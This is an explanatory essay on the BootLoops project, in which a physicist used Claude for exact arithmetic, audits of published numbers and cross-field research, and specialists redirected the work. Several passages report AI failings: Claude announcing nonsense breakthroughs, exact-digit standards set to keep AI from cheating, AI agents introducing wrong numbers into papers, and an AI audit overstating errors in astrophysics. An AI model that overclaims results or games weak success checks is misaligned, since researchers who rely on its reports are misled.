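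F(w) = (1/π) ∫ dθ/(w − cos θ), with θ running from 0 to π,

satisfies (w² − 1)F′ + wF = 0. Applying the left side to the integrand 1/(w − cos θ) gives

(1 − w cos θ)/(w − cos θ)².

This is the derivative with respect to θ of −sin θ/(w − cos θ), which is zero at both θ = 0 and θ = π. The integral from 0 to π is therefore zero, which proves the equation for every w above 1. A program had to find −sin θ/(w − cos θ), but a student can check it in a few lines.

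The Watson integral has three angles, and the expressions are far longer, but a computer algebra system can still differentiate the expressions and confirm that the two sides agree. This check works whether Claude, a program or a person found them.

Differentiation confirms only that W satisfies the order-five equation. A skeptic also has to check that the equation is irreducible and that its symmetry group is the full SO(5). Irreducibility alone would show that W satisfies no equation of lower order. Both checks are calculations on the equation, and a different computer algebra program could repeat them. The main BootLoops paper states these results without giving the details. In October 2026, Schwartz, Noam Elkies and Thomas Grimm were still preparing the full paper on the integral.

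## Guaranteed digits and the rechecking of published numbers

The order-five equation for the Watson integral is exact, but the integral's value at a given set of rates is a decimal that a program has to round. Most numbers in science are decimals like this. BootLoops uses ball arithmetic to compute them with a proven limit on the error, and it applies similar methods to recheck other people's published numbers.

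### How a ball works

A ball has a midpoint and a radius. For example, 3 ± 0.1 stands for every number from 2.9 to 3.1. The ball that results from any operation must contain the right answer for every choice of numbers from the input balls.

Adding two balls means adding their midpoints and their radii, so 3 ± 0.1 plus 2 ± 0.1 is 5 ± 0.2. The product of the same two balls lies between 2.9 × 1.9 = 5.51 and 3.1 × 2.1 = 6.51, a range covered by the ball 6 ± 0.51. The program rounds the midpoint and enlarges the radius to allow for the rounding.

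Division gives no useful answer when the divisor's range includes zero. Dividing 1 by 2 ± 0.1 gives about 0.501 ± 0.026, but dividing 1 by 0.05 ± 0.1 gives an infinite radius because the quotient could be arbitrarily large.

The number of guaranteed digits is the logarithm, to base 10, of the midpoint divided by the radius, so the ball 6 ± 0.0006 has four digits. Mathematicians have worked with guaranteed intervals since the 1960s, and Fredrik Johansson's Arb library made the ball version fast at any precision. BootLoops's own program, Baller, uses Arb.

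### Why Muller's recurrence goes wrong

Muller's recurrence, introduced at the start, shows why such a guarantee can matter. Its hundredth term is about 6.0000000161, but ordinary arithmetic returns 100. Some algebra explains the error. Every sequence that follows the recurrence has the form

xₙ = (a·100ⁿ⁺¹ + b·6ⁿ⁺¹ + c·5ⁿ⁺¹) / (a·100ⁿ + b·6ⁿ + c·5ⁿ).

The starting values 2 and −4 give a = 0, b = −3 and c = 4. Because a = 0, the powers of 100 drop out, and the powers of 6 eventually outweigh those of 5, so the sequence approaches 6.

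Rounding has the same effect as making *a* slightly nonzero. The powers of 100 then grow relative to the powers of 6 by a factor of about 17 at each step, or about 10¹²² over a hundred steps. An error in the sixteenth digit dominates after about 13 steps, and one in the fiftieth digit after about 41, after which the sequence approaches 100.

A common precaution is to repeat a calculation with more digits and see whether the answer changes. That check would be misleading here, because 16 digits and 50 digits both give 100. The computed value settles near 6 only with more than about 120 digits.

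In Schwartz's ball calculation with 50 digits, the thirtieth term is 6.0056486887714211 ± 0.000003. By the hundredth term, the error radius is infinite. With 300 digits, the radius at that term is 3 × 10⁻¹⁴⁶, which guarantees about 146 digits. When a user asks Baller for 16 digits, it raises its working precision from 30 digits to 240 and returns 6.0000000160995649.

Exact fractions would also work here, since the hundredth term is a 79-digit whole number divided by a 78-digit one. But fractions can't represent most logarithms or square roots.

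### When the interval is too wide

The thirtieth term also shows a weakness of ball arithmetic. Its midpoint was correct to within 10⁻¹⁵, but its radius was a few billion times larger than that. A ball always contains the true value, but it can be much wider than necessary because the program treats every ball as unrelated to the others. If x is 0.5 ± 0.1, then x − x is zero, but subtracting the balls gives 0 ± 0.2, as though the two copies of x could differ.

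This becomes a serious problem in statistics, where hundreds of factors may depend on one unknown rate. Suppose a coin gives 500 heads and 500 tails, and its probability of heads, x, lies between 0.49 and 0.51. How much can the probability of the data vary over that range, compared with its value for a fair coin?

Each head contributes a factor of x/0.5 and each tail a factor of (1 − x)/0.5. Both are 1 ± 0.02, and multiplying a thousand such balls gives about 1 ± 400 million. The true ratio lies between 0.81 and 1. The calculated range is so wide because the ball calculation allows x to be 0.51 for every head and 0.49 for every tail at the same time.

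A Taylor form avoids this by keeping track of the shared parameter. It consists of a polynomial of fixed length and a proven bound on everything left out. For the coin, let x = 0.5 + d, where |d| ≤ 0.01. The factor for a head is then 1 + 2d, and for a tail 1 − 2d. Their product is 1 − 4d², so the linear terms cancel before the program replaces d with an interval.

For all 500 pairs, the product begins 1 − 2000d², which lies between 0.8 and 1. The remaining terms add between 0 and 0.02. The ratio must therefore lie between 0.8 and 1.02, which is close to the true range.

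A program could also divide the range of x into about 1,000 small pieces and use ordinary balls on each. That is practical for one parameter, but three parameters would need about a billion pieces.

Schwartz ran into this problem in a calculation on linguistic data. The ordinary interval was 10²² wide, although the true sensitivity to the shared parameter was only a few hundred. Claude wrote ERAS (exact remainder-aware series), a program that uses Taylor forms. It comes with test problems with known answers, and anyone who adapts the program must reproduce those answers. Schwartz has since reused it for the mixture models described earlier and for population genetics.

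A narrow enough interval can even be used to prove that an equation has a solution. For x² = 2 on the interval from 1.4 to 1.5, Newton's method starts from the middle, 1.45, and subtracts (1.45² − 2) divided by the slope, 2x. The slope lies between 2.8 and 3 over the whole interval, so the result lies between 1.413 and 1.416. Because this range is inside the original interval, a theorem guarantees that the original interval contains exactly one solution.

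BootLoops uses the Krawczyk test to check whether several equations have a common solution. Schwartz and David Johnston apply it to the equilibria of a simple model of oxygen in the early atmosphere. Poorly chosen settings can make the test fail when a solution exists, but they can't make it pass when there is none.

### Four verdicts on a published number

The same methods can check a published number. Schwartz sorts the results of these audits into four classes. Suppose a health department publishes scores of 70, 80 and 91 for three clinics, along with their average.

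| Verdict | Example |
|---|---|
| Reproducible from the published inputs | The department gives the average as 80.3, and 241/3 is 80.33... |
| Determined only under an unstated convention | Another average is exactly 2.5, which becomes 3 or 2 depending on how the department rounds halves |
| Undetermined by what was published | The department claims an average above 80.5, but it rounded each score to a whole number first, so the true average could be anywhere from about 79.8 to 80.8 |
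| Impossible to examine | The department publishes an average but no scores |

A program called Recount repeats the published arithmetic with exact fractions, so its own rounding cannot cause a disagreement. When the results differ, Schwartz states the criterion, the size of the difference and the step where it arises, so that others can reproduce it.

These details matter because the auditor can be wrong too. *PaperAnchor* (2026) studied numbers that AI agents had added or changed in papers. About 4% of a random sample of 300 were wrong. Recalculating the numbers caught 11 of the 13 errors a human checker found, while an auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet caught only two. But recalculation also flagged 24 correct numbers, eight of them because the recipe computed the wrong quantity.

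An audit becomes less reliable when it also covers how researchers interpreted their results. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) examines a claim that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. The astrophysicist Paul Torrey looked at a few of the alleged errors in papers he knew. One was that the researchers had overstated how well their galaxy simulations matched observations. Torrey thought their wording was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, and the proposed correction relied on a calibration that the field generally avoids. Schwartz's audits are much narrower because they check only whether a stated rule and the published inputs produce the published number.

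### The ozone limit

US law limits ozone in outdoor air to 0.070 parts per million, or 70 parts per billion. To decide whether a monitoring site complies, officials take the highest eight-hour average for each day, find the fourth-highest of these values in each year, and average the results over three years. They then truncate the average, dropping the extra digits instead of rounding.

Suppose the three yearly values are 0.071, 0.071 and 0.070. Their average is 0.0707. Truncation turns this into 0.070, so the site passes, but rounding would give 0.071 and the site would fail.

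This last step is easy to do exactly by hand. In parts per billion, a site passes if its three yearly values add up to 212 or less. With rounding, the limit would be 211. For the same yearly values, the two conventions disagree only when the total is 212.

But officials have already dropped digits at two earlier stages, from the hourly readings and from the eight-hour averages. Suppose the ozone level stays at 71.9 parts per billion through the eight hours that count in each of the first two years, and at 70.9 in the third. Truncation gives 71, 71 and 70, so the site passes, although the true average is almost 71.6. Rounding at every stage would give 72, 72 and 71, so the site would fail with a final value of 72. At the extreme, losses at all three stages could let a site pass with a true average of just over 72.5.

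Truncating decimals in software can also turn a tiny floating-point error into an error of a whole unit. In Python, 0.29 × 100 comes out as 28.999999999999996, so dropping the decimals gives 28 instead of 29. Calculating with whole numbers and fractions avoids this problem.

Rounding conventions differ between pollutants and places. The California Air Resources Board has its own eight-hour ozone standard, also 0.070, but it generally rounds, so a measurement of 0.0707 counts as 0.071. The federal rule for the larger airborne particles known as PM10 rounds daily values to the nearest 10 micrograms per cubic meter, according to a summary by Iowa DNR, the state's environmental agency. A value of 154 becomes 150, the federal limit.

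These data-handling choices are part of the regulation. When the US Environmental Protection Agency revised its ozone limits, it also revised the rules for handling data (EPA, 2008). A site that passes because of truncation has complied with the law, and an exact calculation can only show how much truncation affects the result.

Schwartz's method is to repeat the whole chain of calculations from public monitoring data, once with truncation and once with rounding. He describes this method in the main BootLoops paper but leaves the number of real sites that would change status to a companion paper, *How truncation and rounding affect attainment of the U.S. ozone standard*.

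### Medicare's star ratings

Medicare rates private health plans from one to five stars, and plans with at least four stars qualify for bonus payments. These payments totaled more than $11.8 billion in 2024, according to TechTarget's *Do MA Star Ratings incentivize consistent quality performance?*, an article on the ratings of 552 Medicare contracts.

Each plan receives scores on many measures of quality. For most measures, the agency that runs Medicare converts scores to stars by clustering, which divides the plans into groups with similar scores. The boundaries between groups are called cut points. Measures based on patient surveys use a different formula.

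A good grouping has a small squared error, which is the sum of the squared differences between each score and its group's average. Suppose six plans score 0, 1, 10, 11, 20 and 21, and we want three groups. The best grouping is {0, 1}, {10, 11} and {20, 21}. Each score is 0.5 from its group's average, so the total squared error is 6 × 0.25 = 1.5.

Lloyd's algorithm, a common clustering method, may miss this. It starts with three guesses for the group averages, assigns every score to the nearest one, recalculates the averages and repeats until nothing changes. If the guesses are 10, 20 and 21, the first four scores are grouped with 10, while 20 and 21 each form their own group. The new averages are 5.5, 20 and 21. No score is closer to a different average, so the algorithm stops with a squared error of 101.

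There are 20 ways to choose three of the six scores as starting guesses; four end at 101 and the other sixteen reach 1.5. Trying several starts usually helps, but it doesn't prove that the best result found is the best possible. *Decision Theory for the Archetype Discovery Problem* (2026) makes the same point about Lloyd's algorithm in one dimension and uses an exact method instead.

That exact method, a dynamic program, dates from a 1958 paper by Walter Fisher. When the scores are in order, each group in the best solution is an unbroken run. Let E(j, t) be the smallest squared error for the first j scores in t groups. If the last group starts just after score i, the earlier groups must be the best arrangement of the first i scores. Therefore

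E(j, t) = the smallest value, over all i, of E(i, t − 1) + the squared error of scores i + 1 to j.

The program starts with one group and works up, saving each result for reuse. For the six scores, the last step has only four possibilities, because the first two groups need at least one score each.

| Last group | Smallest error for the other scores in two groups | Error of the last group | Total |
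|---|---|---|---|
| {21} | 61.17 | 0 | 61.17 |
| {20, 21} | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| {11, 20, 21} | 0.5 | 60.67 | 61.17 |
| {10, 11, 20, 21} | 0 | 101 | 101 |

The smallest total is 1.5, and since the table covers every possible last group, no other grouping can have a smaller total. The method is still fast on real data. With 500 different scores and five groups, there are about 2.6 billion ways to place the cut points, but the program needs only about half a million comparisons.

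The regulation for Medicare's plan ratings, as reproduced by FindLaw, specifies hierarchical clustering with mean resampling, not Lloyd's algorithm. Hierarchical clustering starts with every score in its own group and repeatedly merges two groups. A standard version always chooses the merger that adds least to the squared error. It would solve the six-plan example correctly, but it can fail on other data because it never undoes a merger.

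To divide the scores 0, 3, 5 and 8 into two groups, the method first merges 3 and 5, because that merger adds the least squared error. It then adds either 0 or 8 to that group, for a total squared error of 12.67. The best division is {0, 3} and {5, 8}, with an error of 9, but the first merger has already ruled it out. If the method adds 0, the plan that scored 5 ends up in the lower group, although the best division would put it in the upper one.

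Mean resampling then moves the official cut points further from the optimum. The agency randomly divides the scores into ten parts and repeats the clustering ten times, leaving out a different part each time. It then averages the cut points. This makes them less sensitive to a few unusual plans, but the averages need not minimize the squared error for the full set of scores.

A published cut point can therefore follow the regulation and still differ from the one the dynamic program finds. The difference would mean that the agency's procedure misses the minimum squared error, not that anyone made an arithmetic mistake. Switching to the exact optimum would lose whatever stability the resampling provides.

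A changed cut point also may not change a plan's overall rating. If the overall rating is the average of 30 equally weighted measures, rounded to the nearest half star, one more star on one measure raises the average by 0.033. That changes the rounded result only about 7% of the time. The choice of measures can matter far more. A judge ruled for the health insurer Clover Health, finding that the agency had improperly included 20 measures in its calculation. Becker's reports in *CMS rewrites MA star ratings calculations mid-game* that the rating of Clover's largest contract rose from 3.5 to 4.5 stars.

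Schwartz compares the published cut points with the exact optimum in a companion paper, *Stars misaligned*. The title suggests that he found differences, but the main paper gives no figures for them and mentions no response from Medicare or the EPA.

Medicare has reconsidered a clustering method before, in its separate ratings for hospitals. *cms star ratings*, an undated critique of those ratings, found that the agency's program ran the clustering for only one round, so the results could depend on the order of the data. In the six-plan example, starting from 0, 1 and 20, stopping Lloyd's algorithm after one round leaves a squared error of 101.17, which a second round reduces to 1.5.

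The agency later reviewed the hospital program and asked for public comments. In *cms star reply*, the same critic writes that the agency acknowledged the problems in its request. The critic would prefer to drop the method, because the hospitals' scores are spread smoothly, with no natural gaps for dividing them, but recommends running more rounds if the agency keeps it.

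## How domain experts redirected the BootLoops projects

The critic of Medicare's hospital ratings knew that the scores had no natural gaps, and so could question the clustering itself as well as the arithmetic. Schwartz had that kind of knowledge in particle physics, but in most of the other fields where BootLoops was used, he had to rely on specialists.

### From supervising Claude to choosing problems for it

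In the physics project that Schwartz described in March 2026, he guided Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation about the strong nuclear force without opening a file. The project used 36 million tokens and replaced about a year of ordinary work, though it was exhausting. Sina's *哈佛物理教授用Claude三个月横扫18个领域36个难题后，他总结出了一套可复现的AI科研框架* (2026), a Chinese summary of Schwartz's October essay, reports that he compared the model to a very able graduate student who worked twenty times faster. But he had to correct its writing sentence by sentence and keep pulling it back from side issues and dead ends.

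Schwartz came to see this as an impedance mismatch, a physicist's term for two systems that work well separately but pass little energy to each other. He stopped trying to make Claude work like a scientist and looked for problems that suited it, which he calls "Claude-shaped". These problems hold back one field even though mathematicians, physicists or computer scientists already know how to solve them. They suit Claude because it knows something about every field, writes good code and reads papers and data very quickly.

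Schwartz began in the summer, after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, by having it gather programs for Feynman integrals, written in four programming languages, into one toolkit. In about twenty minutes, Claude reproduced the results of one of his own papers, whose code had taken him weeks to write. It also identified a step where he had used a slow algorithm. Schwartz still had to choose the direction, because Claude tended to stay with integrals whose answers contain only logarithms and related functions. He pushed it toward elliptic ones.

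When Claude announced a breakthrough in physics, Schwartz could tell at once whether it was real, and often it was nonsense. In other fields he didn't know enough to object. Sadeghi, Nakamura and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in *Opportunities and challenges of generative AI in the research lifecycle*, where newcomers to a subject may be unsure what to ask and which points need a closer look. Schwartz therefore took the results to specialists, one field at a time. Almost every time, they found nothing wrong with the technical work but saw little reason for their colleagues to care about it.

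### A forest that nobody thought was neutral

Neutral biodiversity theory concerns how much of the rise and fall of species in a forest is luck. In 2001 the ecologist Stephen Hubbell proposed that it might all be luck, with every tree equally likely to die or reproduce, whatever its species. Luck changes a large forest slowly. Suppose a forest has 20,000 trees, including 2,000 of one species, and the offspring of a randomly chosen tree replaces each tree that dies. After 20,000 deaths, the species will typically have gained or lost about 60 trees, so a gain of 300 would be very hard to explain by luck.

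In 2005 Rampal Etienne derived an equation that allows, in principle, an exact test of neutral theory. Claude solved it for Barro Colorado Island in the Panama Canal, the tropical forest that ecologists have monitored most closely. According to Sina, the mix of tree species there was changing 4.5 times as fast as the theory allows. Schwartz showed this to James O'Dwyer, a plant biologist and an expert on the theory. O'Dwyer admired the calculation but expected most ecologists to be unimpressed, because they already knew that luck alone could not explain a real forest.

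Exactness added little to this answer. If an approximate method had put the theory's limit 10% too high, the ratio would have been 4.1 instead of 4.5, and the conclusion would have been the same. If ecologists were already 99% sure of that conclusion, a proof could raise their confidence by only one percentage point.

O'Dwyer suggested using the theory as a baseline. Ecologists could subtract the changes that luck would produce and study what remained, which is where natural selection, competition and differences between species show up. In the imaginary forest, luck would be enough to explain a species gaining 50 trees, but a gain of 300 would need another explanation.

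Precision can matter much more for this question. If a measured change is 100 and the baseline is 90, the remainder is 10, and a 5% error in the baseline changes the remainder by almost half.

O'Dwyer, Schwartz and Claude then built a minimal model of how trees live and die. It closely matches the measurements, and they are trying to extend it from Panama to forest plots around the world. Those plots will test the model more rigorously, since it could fit the forest it was built to describe and still fail elsewhere. Schwartz joked that he had become a Claude operator who translated its formulas for O'Dwyer.

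### From single mutations to pairs

Claude's work on mutation frequencies changed direction in a similar way. Geneticists can count how many chromosomes in a sample carry each mutation. In a sample of four, a mutation may appear on one, two or three chromosomes. If the population has stayed the same size and natural selection plays no part, the expected numbers of mutations in these three groups are in the ratio 6 : 3 : 2. Harmful mutations rarely become common, so they increase the share that appear on only one chromosome.

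A formula from 1992 describes this effect of selection as an integral. Claude solved the integral exactly and applied the result to gnomAD, the largest public database of human genetic variants, using protein-coding DNA from about 730,000 people. Claude's report was enthusiastic, but Schwartz did not know what to make of it. He wrote to three biologists for their opinions and eventually brought in Michael Desai, a colleague at Harvard. Desai also liked the mathematics but thought the question had limited scientific value. He suggested studying pairs of neighboring mutations on the same chromosome.

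Counting mutations in pairs captures information that separate counts leave out. In one sample of four chromosomes, two might have both mutations and two neither. In another, one might have both, one only the first, one only the second, and one neither. Each mutation appears twice in each sample, so the separate counts are identical.

If each mutation happened only once, simple copying could not produce the second sample. If the later mutation happened on a chromosome that already had the earlier one, no descendant would have the later one alone. If it happened on a chromosome without the earlier one, no descendant would have both. Two chromosomes must have exchanged DNA. In an ordinary crossover, they swap everything beyond some point, which rarely falls between two mutations that are close together. In gene conversion, one chromosome receives a copy of a short stretch of the other, and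 that stretch may include one mutation but not the other.

Claude analyzed 5.7 billion pairs of neighboring mutations in the genomes of 113 Gambians. It used several tools from pure mathematics, including inequality certificates, which rewrite an inequality so that it is easy to see that it holds. For example, x² − 2x + 2 is always positive because it equals (x − 1)² + 1. Gene conversion explained about 95% of the pairs' departures from the standard model of ancestry.

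Sina reports that nearly all the classic analyses of linked mutations ignore gene conversion, including those that reconstruct ancient populations or locate disease genes. If so, this result could affect far more research than the first one. The 95% figure is less certain. A mutation that happens twice also produces the same four combinations, so the figure depends on how well the analysis separates the two explanations.

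Desai's suggestion did not replace the original question. The paper with Desai that Schwartz cites, *An exact solution for the site-frequency spectrum of a selected allele*, is about counts of single mutations. Specialists can also use the exact counts as reference values to check where three standard programs, polyDFE, dadi and fastDFE, can be trusted.

### The other specialist co-authors

The main BootLoops paper cites 18 companion papers, including the unfinished one on the Watson integral, and seven of the 18 have specialist co-authors. Schwartz describes there what the exact methods add to earlier practice, but he does not record what Claude first proposed in these projects or what each co-author changed.

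| Project | Co-authors | Earlier practice | What BootLoops adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary trees (two papers) | Scott Edwards, Paul Lewis | Estimates from random samples | Exact evidence for small trees |
| Mixture models | Subhabrata Sen | Evidence treated as intractable | Exact evidence for data in categories |
| Gene bursting | Martin Hemberg | Likelihoods with unknown rounding error | A guaranteed error bound |
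| Mutation frequencies | Michael Desai | Programs that fail under strong selection | Exact expected counts |
| Atmospheric oxygen | David Johnston | Equilibria located numerically | Proof that an equilibrium exists |
| Watson integral | Noam Elkies, Thomas Grimm | Formulas only when two rates are equal | Proof that no similar formula exists in general |

Lewis helped develop stepping-stone sampling, one of the methods that the exact fractions could replace for small trees. He therefore knew from experience how accurate the usual estimates are, which Claude could not establish from its calculation alone.

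Gene bursting is one problem where rounding is only part of the difficulty. Many genes produce RNA in short bursts separated by long silences, and biologists infer burst size and frequency from the number of RNA molecules in each cell. In a common simple model, a gene with ten bursts per RNA lifetime, averaging one molecule each, and a gene with one burst per lifetime, averaging ten molecules, both average 10 molecules per cell. Their variances are 20 and 110, so the spread distinguishes them.

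But the measurement may miss most of the molecules. If it detects one in ten, both averages fall to 1, and the variances become 1.1 and 2. This makes the two genes much harder to tell apart, and guaranteed digits do not restore the lost information. A biologist who works with such data would know to ask about the detection rate.

The oxygen project is about the Great Oxidation, when oxygen became a lasting part of the atmosphere more than two billion years ago. Even a simple equation can produce a sudden rise like this. If the oxygen level x changes at the rate −x(x − 1)(x − 3), it can stay constant at 0, 1 or 3. From just below 1 it falls to 0, and from just above 1 it rises to 3. BootLoops can prove that a model has such equilibria, but an earth scientist has to decide which processes belong in the equation.

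The Watson integral needed no specialist to make it interesting, because mathematicians already wanted to know whether a general formula existed.

### The papers Schwartz signed alone

Schwartz is the only author of the other eleven papers. Six are about Feynman integrals, string theory or the toolkit's programs, all fairly close to his own work. The remaining five are about clinical trials, Medicare's star ratings, the ozone limit, disputed authorship and the Voynich manuscript. He may have had expert advice on these too, since the main paper thanks 23 people for advice and collaboration.

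For Medicare and ozone, written rules already supply some of what a specialist would. The ozone regulation specifies what to measure, how to process the readings and what limit applies, so an outsider can work out whether a site passes. But a rule's text may not be enough to judge whether a discrepancy matters. Someone who works on Medicare's ratings would first ask whether the exact optimum is the goal, since the official procedure is also meant to provide stability.

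Clinical trials also have stated limits, but a trial statistician could say whether a difference of 0.1 percentage points would change the design.

The other two papers address questions that many people already find interesting, but the answers are easier to check in one than in the other. *Measuring shared authorship in the Federalist Papers, Shakespeare and the Bible* includes some cases where the author is known. Most of the 85 Federalist Papers have an undisputed author, so a researcher can test a method on those before turning to the disputed ones. *How the Voynich Manuscript was written* has no known cases and has to use planted texts instead. Specialists in medieval manuscripts would be the best judges of whether those texts are realistic.

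### What an expert supplies

In both ecology and genetics, the expert contributed mainly by choosing a different quantity to calculate. O'Dwyer changed the question from whether luck explains the forest to what remains after subtracting the effect of luck, and Desai changed the focus from single mutations to pairs of mutations. Both changes required knowing what colleagues already believed. A model may have read the same papers, but papers often leave out what everyone in the field takes for granted.

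An expert can also say how large the current errors are and whether they matter. For evolutionary trees, whether they matter depends on how close the evidence for rival trees usually is, so a short conversation about typical data could save weeks of calculation.

Known cases are easiest to find in fields where researchers already collect them. Many economics journals require researchers to publish their data and code, and Schwartz used this material in a project with the economists Isaiah Andrews and Jesse Shapiro. Sina reports that they converted about 30,000 programs from commercial software such as MATLAB and Stata into open-source code. The articles provided the questions, the data and the answers for comparison.

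Schwartz and colleagues flagged discrepancies in 3,460 (78%) of 4,452 articles in five journals. They made a calculation more than ten times faster without losing accuracy in 496 articles, and developed a new extension in 923. Each extension had to fit the original article's goals and assumptions, so the economists who wrote the article had in effect already chosen the extension's direction.

The count of discrepancies is harder to interpret because it includes both small differences, such as a table showing 0.12 where the code gives 0.13, and reversals, such as a table showing a benefit where the code gives a loss. An economist has to identify which ones change a conclusion.

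A standard of success is most useful when researchers fix it before they see the results. For Feynman integrals, Schwartz required thirty matching digits, which the BootLoops website describes as a way to keep AI from cheating. Ecology has no equivalent, because a model of a forest will never match the data to thirty digits. Someone has to decide in advance which measurements the model should predict and how closely. If a researcher instead tries twenty independent measures of success, and a worthless model has a 5% chance of meeting each one by luck, the model has a 64% chance of meeting at least one.

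Finally, an expert can decide to stop. Schwartz and 19 collaborators started with about 400 candidate questions and finished 36 manuscripts. Claude could have kept producing correct results for many of the others, but expert attention is much scarcer than correct results. If a specialist needed one day to judge each candidate, all 400 would take more than a year and a half of working days, so it makes sense to ask whether anyone wants an answer before calculating it.

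### Science in the gaps between fields

Based on the project, Schwartz thinks language models could "fill in the convex hull of humanity's scientific corpus." The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest shape without dents that contains them, like a rubber band stretched around pins. Here the points are existing knowledge, and the area inside the shape contains every combination of a method from one field with a question from another. Schwartz argues that much of this area is unexplored because hardly anyone knows both fields.

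Eighteen fields with ten methods and ten questions each would give 30,600 ways to apply a method from one field to a question from another. The link between Feynman integrals and Bayesian evidence shows that some of these combinations work, but we can't tell from the count how many are worth exploring.

A combination may also be missing because nobody needs it. The 2009 method behind Mixalot, for example, never became widely used software. Perhaps the people who needed it never heard of it, as Schwartz's argument suggests, or perhaps they found their approximate answers good enough. O'Dwyer's first reaction suggests that approximate answers were good enough in the case of the forest calculation. The work on pairs of mutations supports Schwartz's explanation, since tools from pure mathematics helped with a question that a geneticist wanted answered.

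Rahaman (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, tested a related idea on 16,068 papers about language models. His method breaks papers into small ideas, then estimates whether each new combination makes sense and whether any existing group of researchers is likely to propose it. Using only papers from before 2025, he selected less than 1% of the possible combinations and checked how many appeared in papers from 2025. The selected combinations appeared at 35.9 times the rate expected by chance. At that rate, a selection of 0.5% of the possible combinations, for example, would include about 18% of those that appeared in 2025.

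This suggests that useful combinations are partly predictable. Strictly novel combinations were much harder to find. When Rahaman favored combinations that no group was likely to propose, the method found them at 3.24 times the chance rate, which would be only 1.6% of them in the same example. The test also covered only one field, so it provides little evidence about carrying a method from physics to ecology.

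Rahaman also argues that language models tend to recombine ideas from the most crowded parts of the literature. Claude's habit of staying with logarithms is consistent with this. A model trained on every field may be able to connect them, but it won't necessarily propose the unusual connections.

Many of the ideas that models propose fail to interest specialists. Xuemei Gu and Mario Krenn built SciMuse, a system that combines a language model with a map of concepts from 58 million papers to suggest research ideas for particular scientists. Frontier's *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 100 research group leaders rated over 4,400 of these ideas and found about a quarter interesting. This rate is higher than Schwartz's first conversations would suggest, but the two are hard to compare because the group leaders were judging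 suggestions tailored to them, whereas O'Dwyer and Desai were judging finished calculations.

### How much the 36 manuscripts prove

Thirty-six manuscripts in three months, or nearly three a week, is strong evidence that a physicist with Claude, BootLoops and willing collaborators can produce papers quickly across many fields. It is unclear how much of that speed came from BootLoops, because no similar team did the same work with Claude and ordinary software. The number of manuscripts also doesn't indicate how many of them other researchers will use.

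Schwartz, the toolkit's author, wrote the account of expert steering, and Anthropic, which paid for the project and sells Claude, published it. Their stake in the project is less of a problem for the unflattering parts. Neither had an obvious reason to invent the claim that specialists found Claude's first results dull, and Anthropic admits this in its introduction to Schwartz's essay.

The claim that the new questions were better has weaker support. The main judges were O'Dwyer and Desai, who had suggested the questions and then worked on them. Specialists who agreed to collaborate were probably more enthusiastic than those who did not. A better test is whether ecologists and geneticists outside the projects use the results.

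The specialists rarely found technical mistakes, which is also surprising because Schwartz often caught Claude talking nonsense in physics. BootLoops's checks may explain part of the difference, and so may the kind of claim, since a carefully checked number is easier to get right than a breakthrough. But some errors may have escaped both Schwartz and the specialists, because an ecologist may not be able to check an unfamiliar method from mathematical physics, and Schwartz could not judge the ecology.

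Researchers could test the effect of expert redirection by randomly choosing half of the candidate questions for experts to redirect and leaving the rest as Claude proposed them. Other specialists could then rate the results without knowing which projects experts had redirected. If 50% of the redirected projects and 25% of the others proved interesting, about 60 projects in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Thirty-six manuscripts would be too few, but 400 candidate questions would be more than enough.

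## Who chose the problem in other AI-assisted research

Other projects from 2026 also allow a comparison, though a less controlled one than a randomized trial. In three of them, specialists supplied the problem or changed it partway through, and Claude then helped solve it.

### A public challenge in particle physics

Matt von Hippel, a science writer, used to calculate scattering amplitudes, which physicists use to work out how likely each outcome of a particle collision is. In *It Only Counts When AI Gets to My Field* (2026), he named several long-standing problems that AI would have to solve before he began to worry. One was to find the six-particle amplitude in N=4 super Yang–Mills theory to nine loops. This theory is a simplified relative of the one that describes the strong nuclear force. It doesn't describe real particles, but physicists use it to test new methods.

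Lance Dixon of Stanford University and the SLAC laboratory had led the work from three loops in 2011 to the record of eight in 2023, according to 张 (2026) in *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算*, a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. Specialists also chose nine loops as the test. Von Hippel took the idea from a conference in Dixon's honor, where the physicist Anastasia Volovich had proposed it as the benchmark for any "AI takeover". He liked it because the difficulty lay in the amount of computation. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, von Hippel (2026) explains that a problem that needs a new idea makes a poor test, because nobody can say how hard the idea is to find until someone has found it.

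By the end of August, two physicists at Anthropic had told him that Claude had the answer. They had run Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Science, the company's system for researchers. The prompt only stated the problem, according to 新智元's *Claude刷新物理学世界纪录！单挑基于杨振宁理论9圈难题* (2026), a Chinese account of the project. The physicists then told Claude they were going to bed and it should keep working and report every four to six hours.

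Claude used the bootstrap, a method that Dixon and his collaborators had developed over many years. Like the search for Feynman integrals in BootLoops, it starts with a list of possible functions, then uses physical requirements to rule out combinations until only one is left.

Claude calculated the six-particle amplitude in two ways. One was to work on the amplitude directly, using Python and the SymPy library. The other was to find a simpler quantity, called a form factor, and convert it into the amplitude with a relation known as antipodal duality. This second method would have had 1.85 million unknowns, too many for the computer's memory even with the zeros left out of the table of equations. Claude reduced these to 76,000 by using the duality to guess part of the answer and symmetry to simplify the rest. The calculation used only whole numbers, and Claude could repeat it with different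 large primes, much as BootLoops does for evolutionary trees.

张 reports that the two routes agreed on all of the more than 100,000 nonzero coefficients. Each route cost between $1,000 and $2,000. About $100 of the direct route's cost was for ordinary computing, and nearly all the rest was for running Claude.

Anthropic then asked Dixon to check the result. His group already had tools for testing candidate answers, because it was training its own neural networks to predict amplitudes at higher loops. After two weeks, Dixon confirmed that Claude's answer was right.

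No human redirected the calculation while it was under way. The direction came from Dixon's earlier papers, and *It Got to My Field* (von Hippel, 2026) describes the problem as one with "a clear recipe, honed and explained over multiple papers." Von Hippel had wrongly expected the recipe to need so much computing at nine loops that someone would have to invent a new technique. Song He and two colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences also reached nine loops, and published their core data eight days before Anthropic's announcement. They had built the framework themselves and used GPT-6 for some of the constraints, so specialists could do most of the work with much less help from a model.

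The evidence that the answer is correct is stronger than the evidence that Claude worked almost alone. The files are public and Dixon has checked them, but von Hippel hasn't seen Claude's logs and relies on what Anthropic's physicists told him. Anthropic paid him to write about the result, but he signed no nondisclosure agreement and says the company asked only for clarifications and more scientific detail. He points out that Fable 5.1 is publicly available, so other physicists will soon discover any exaggeration.

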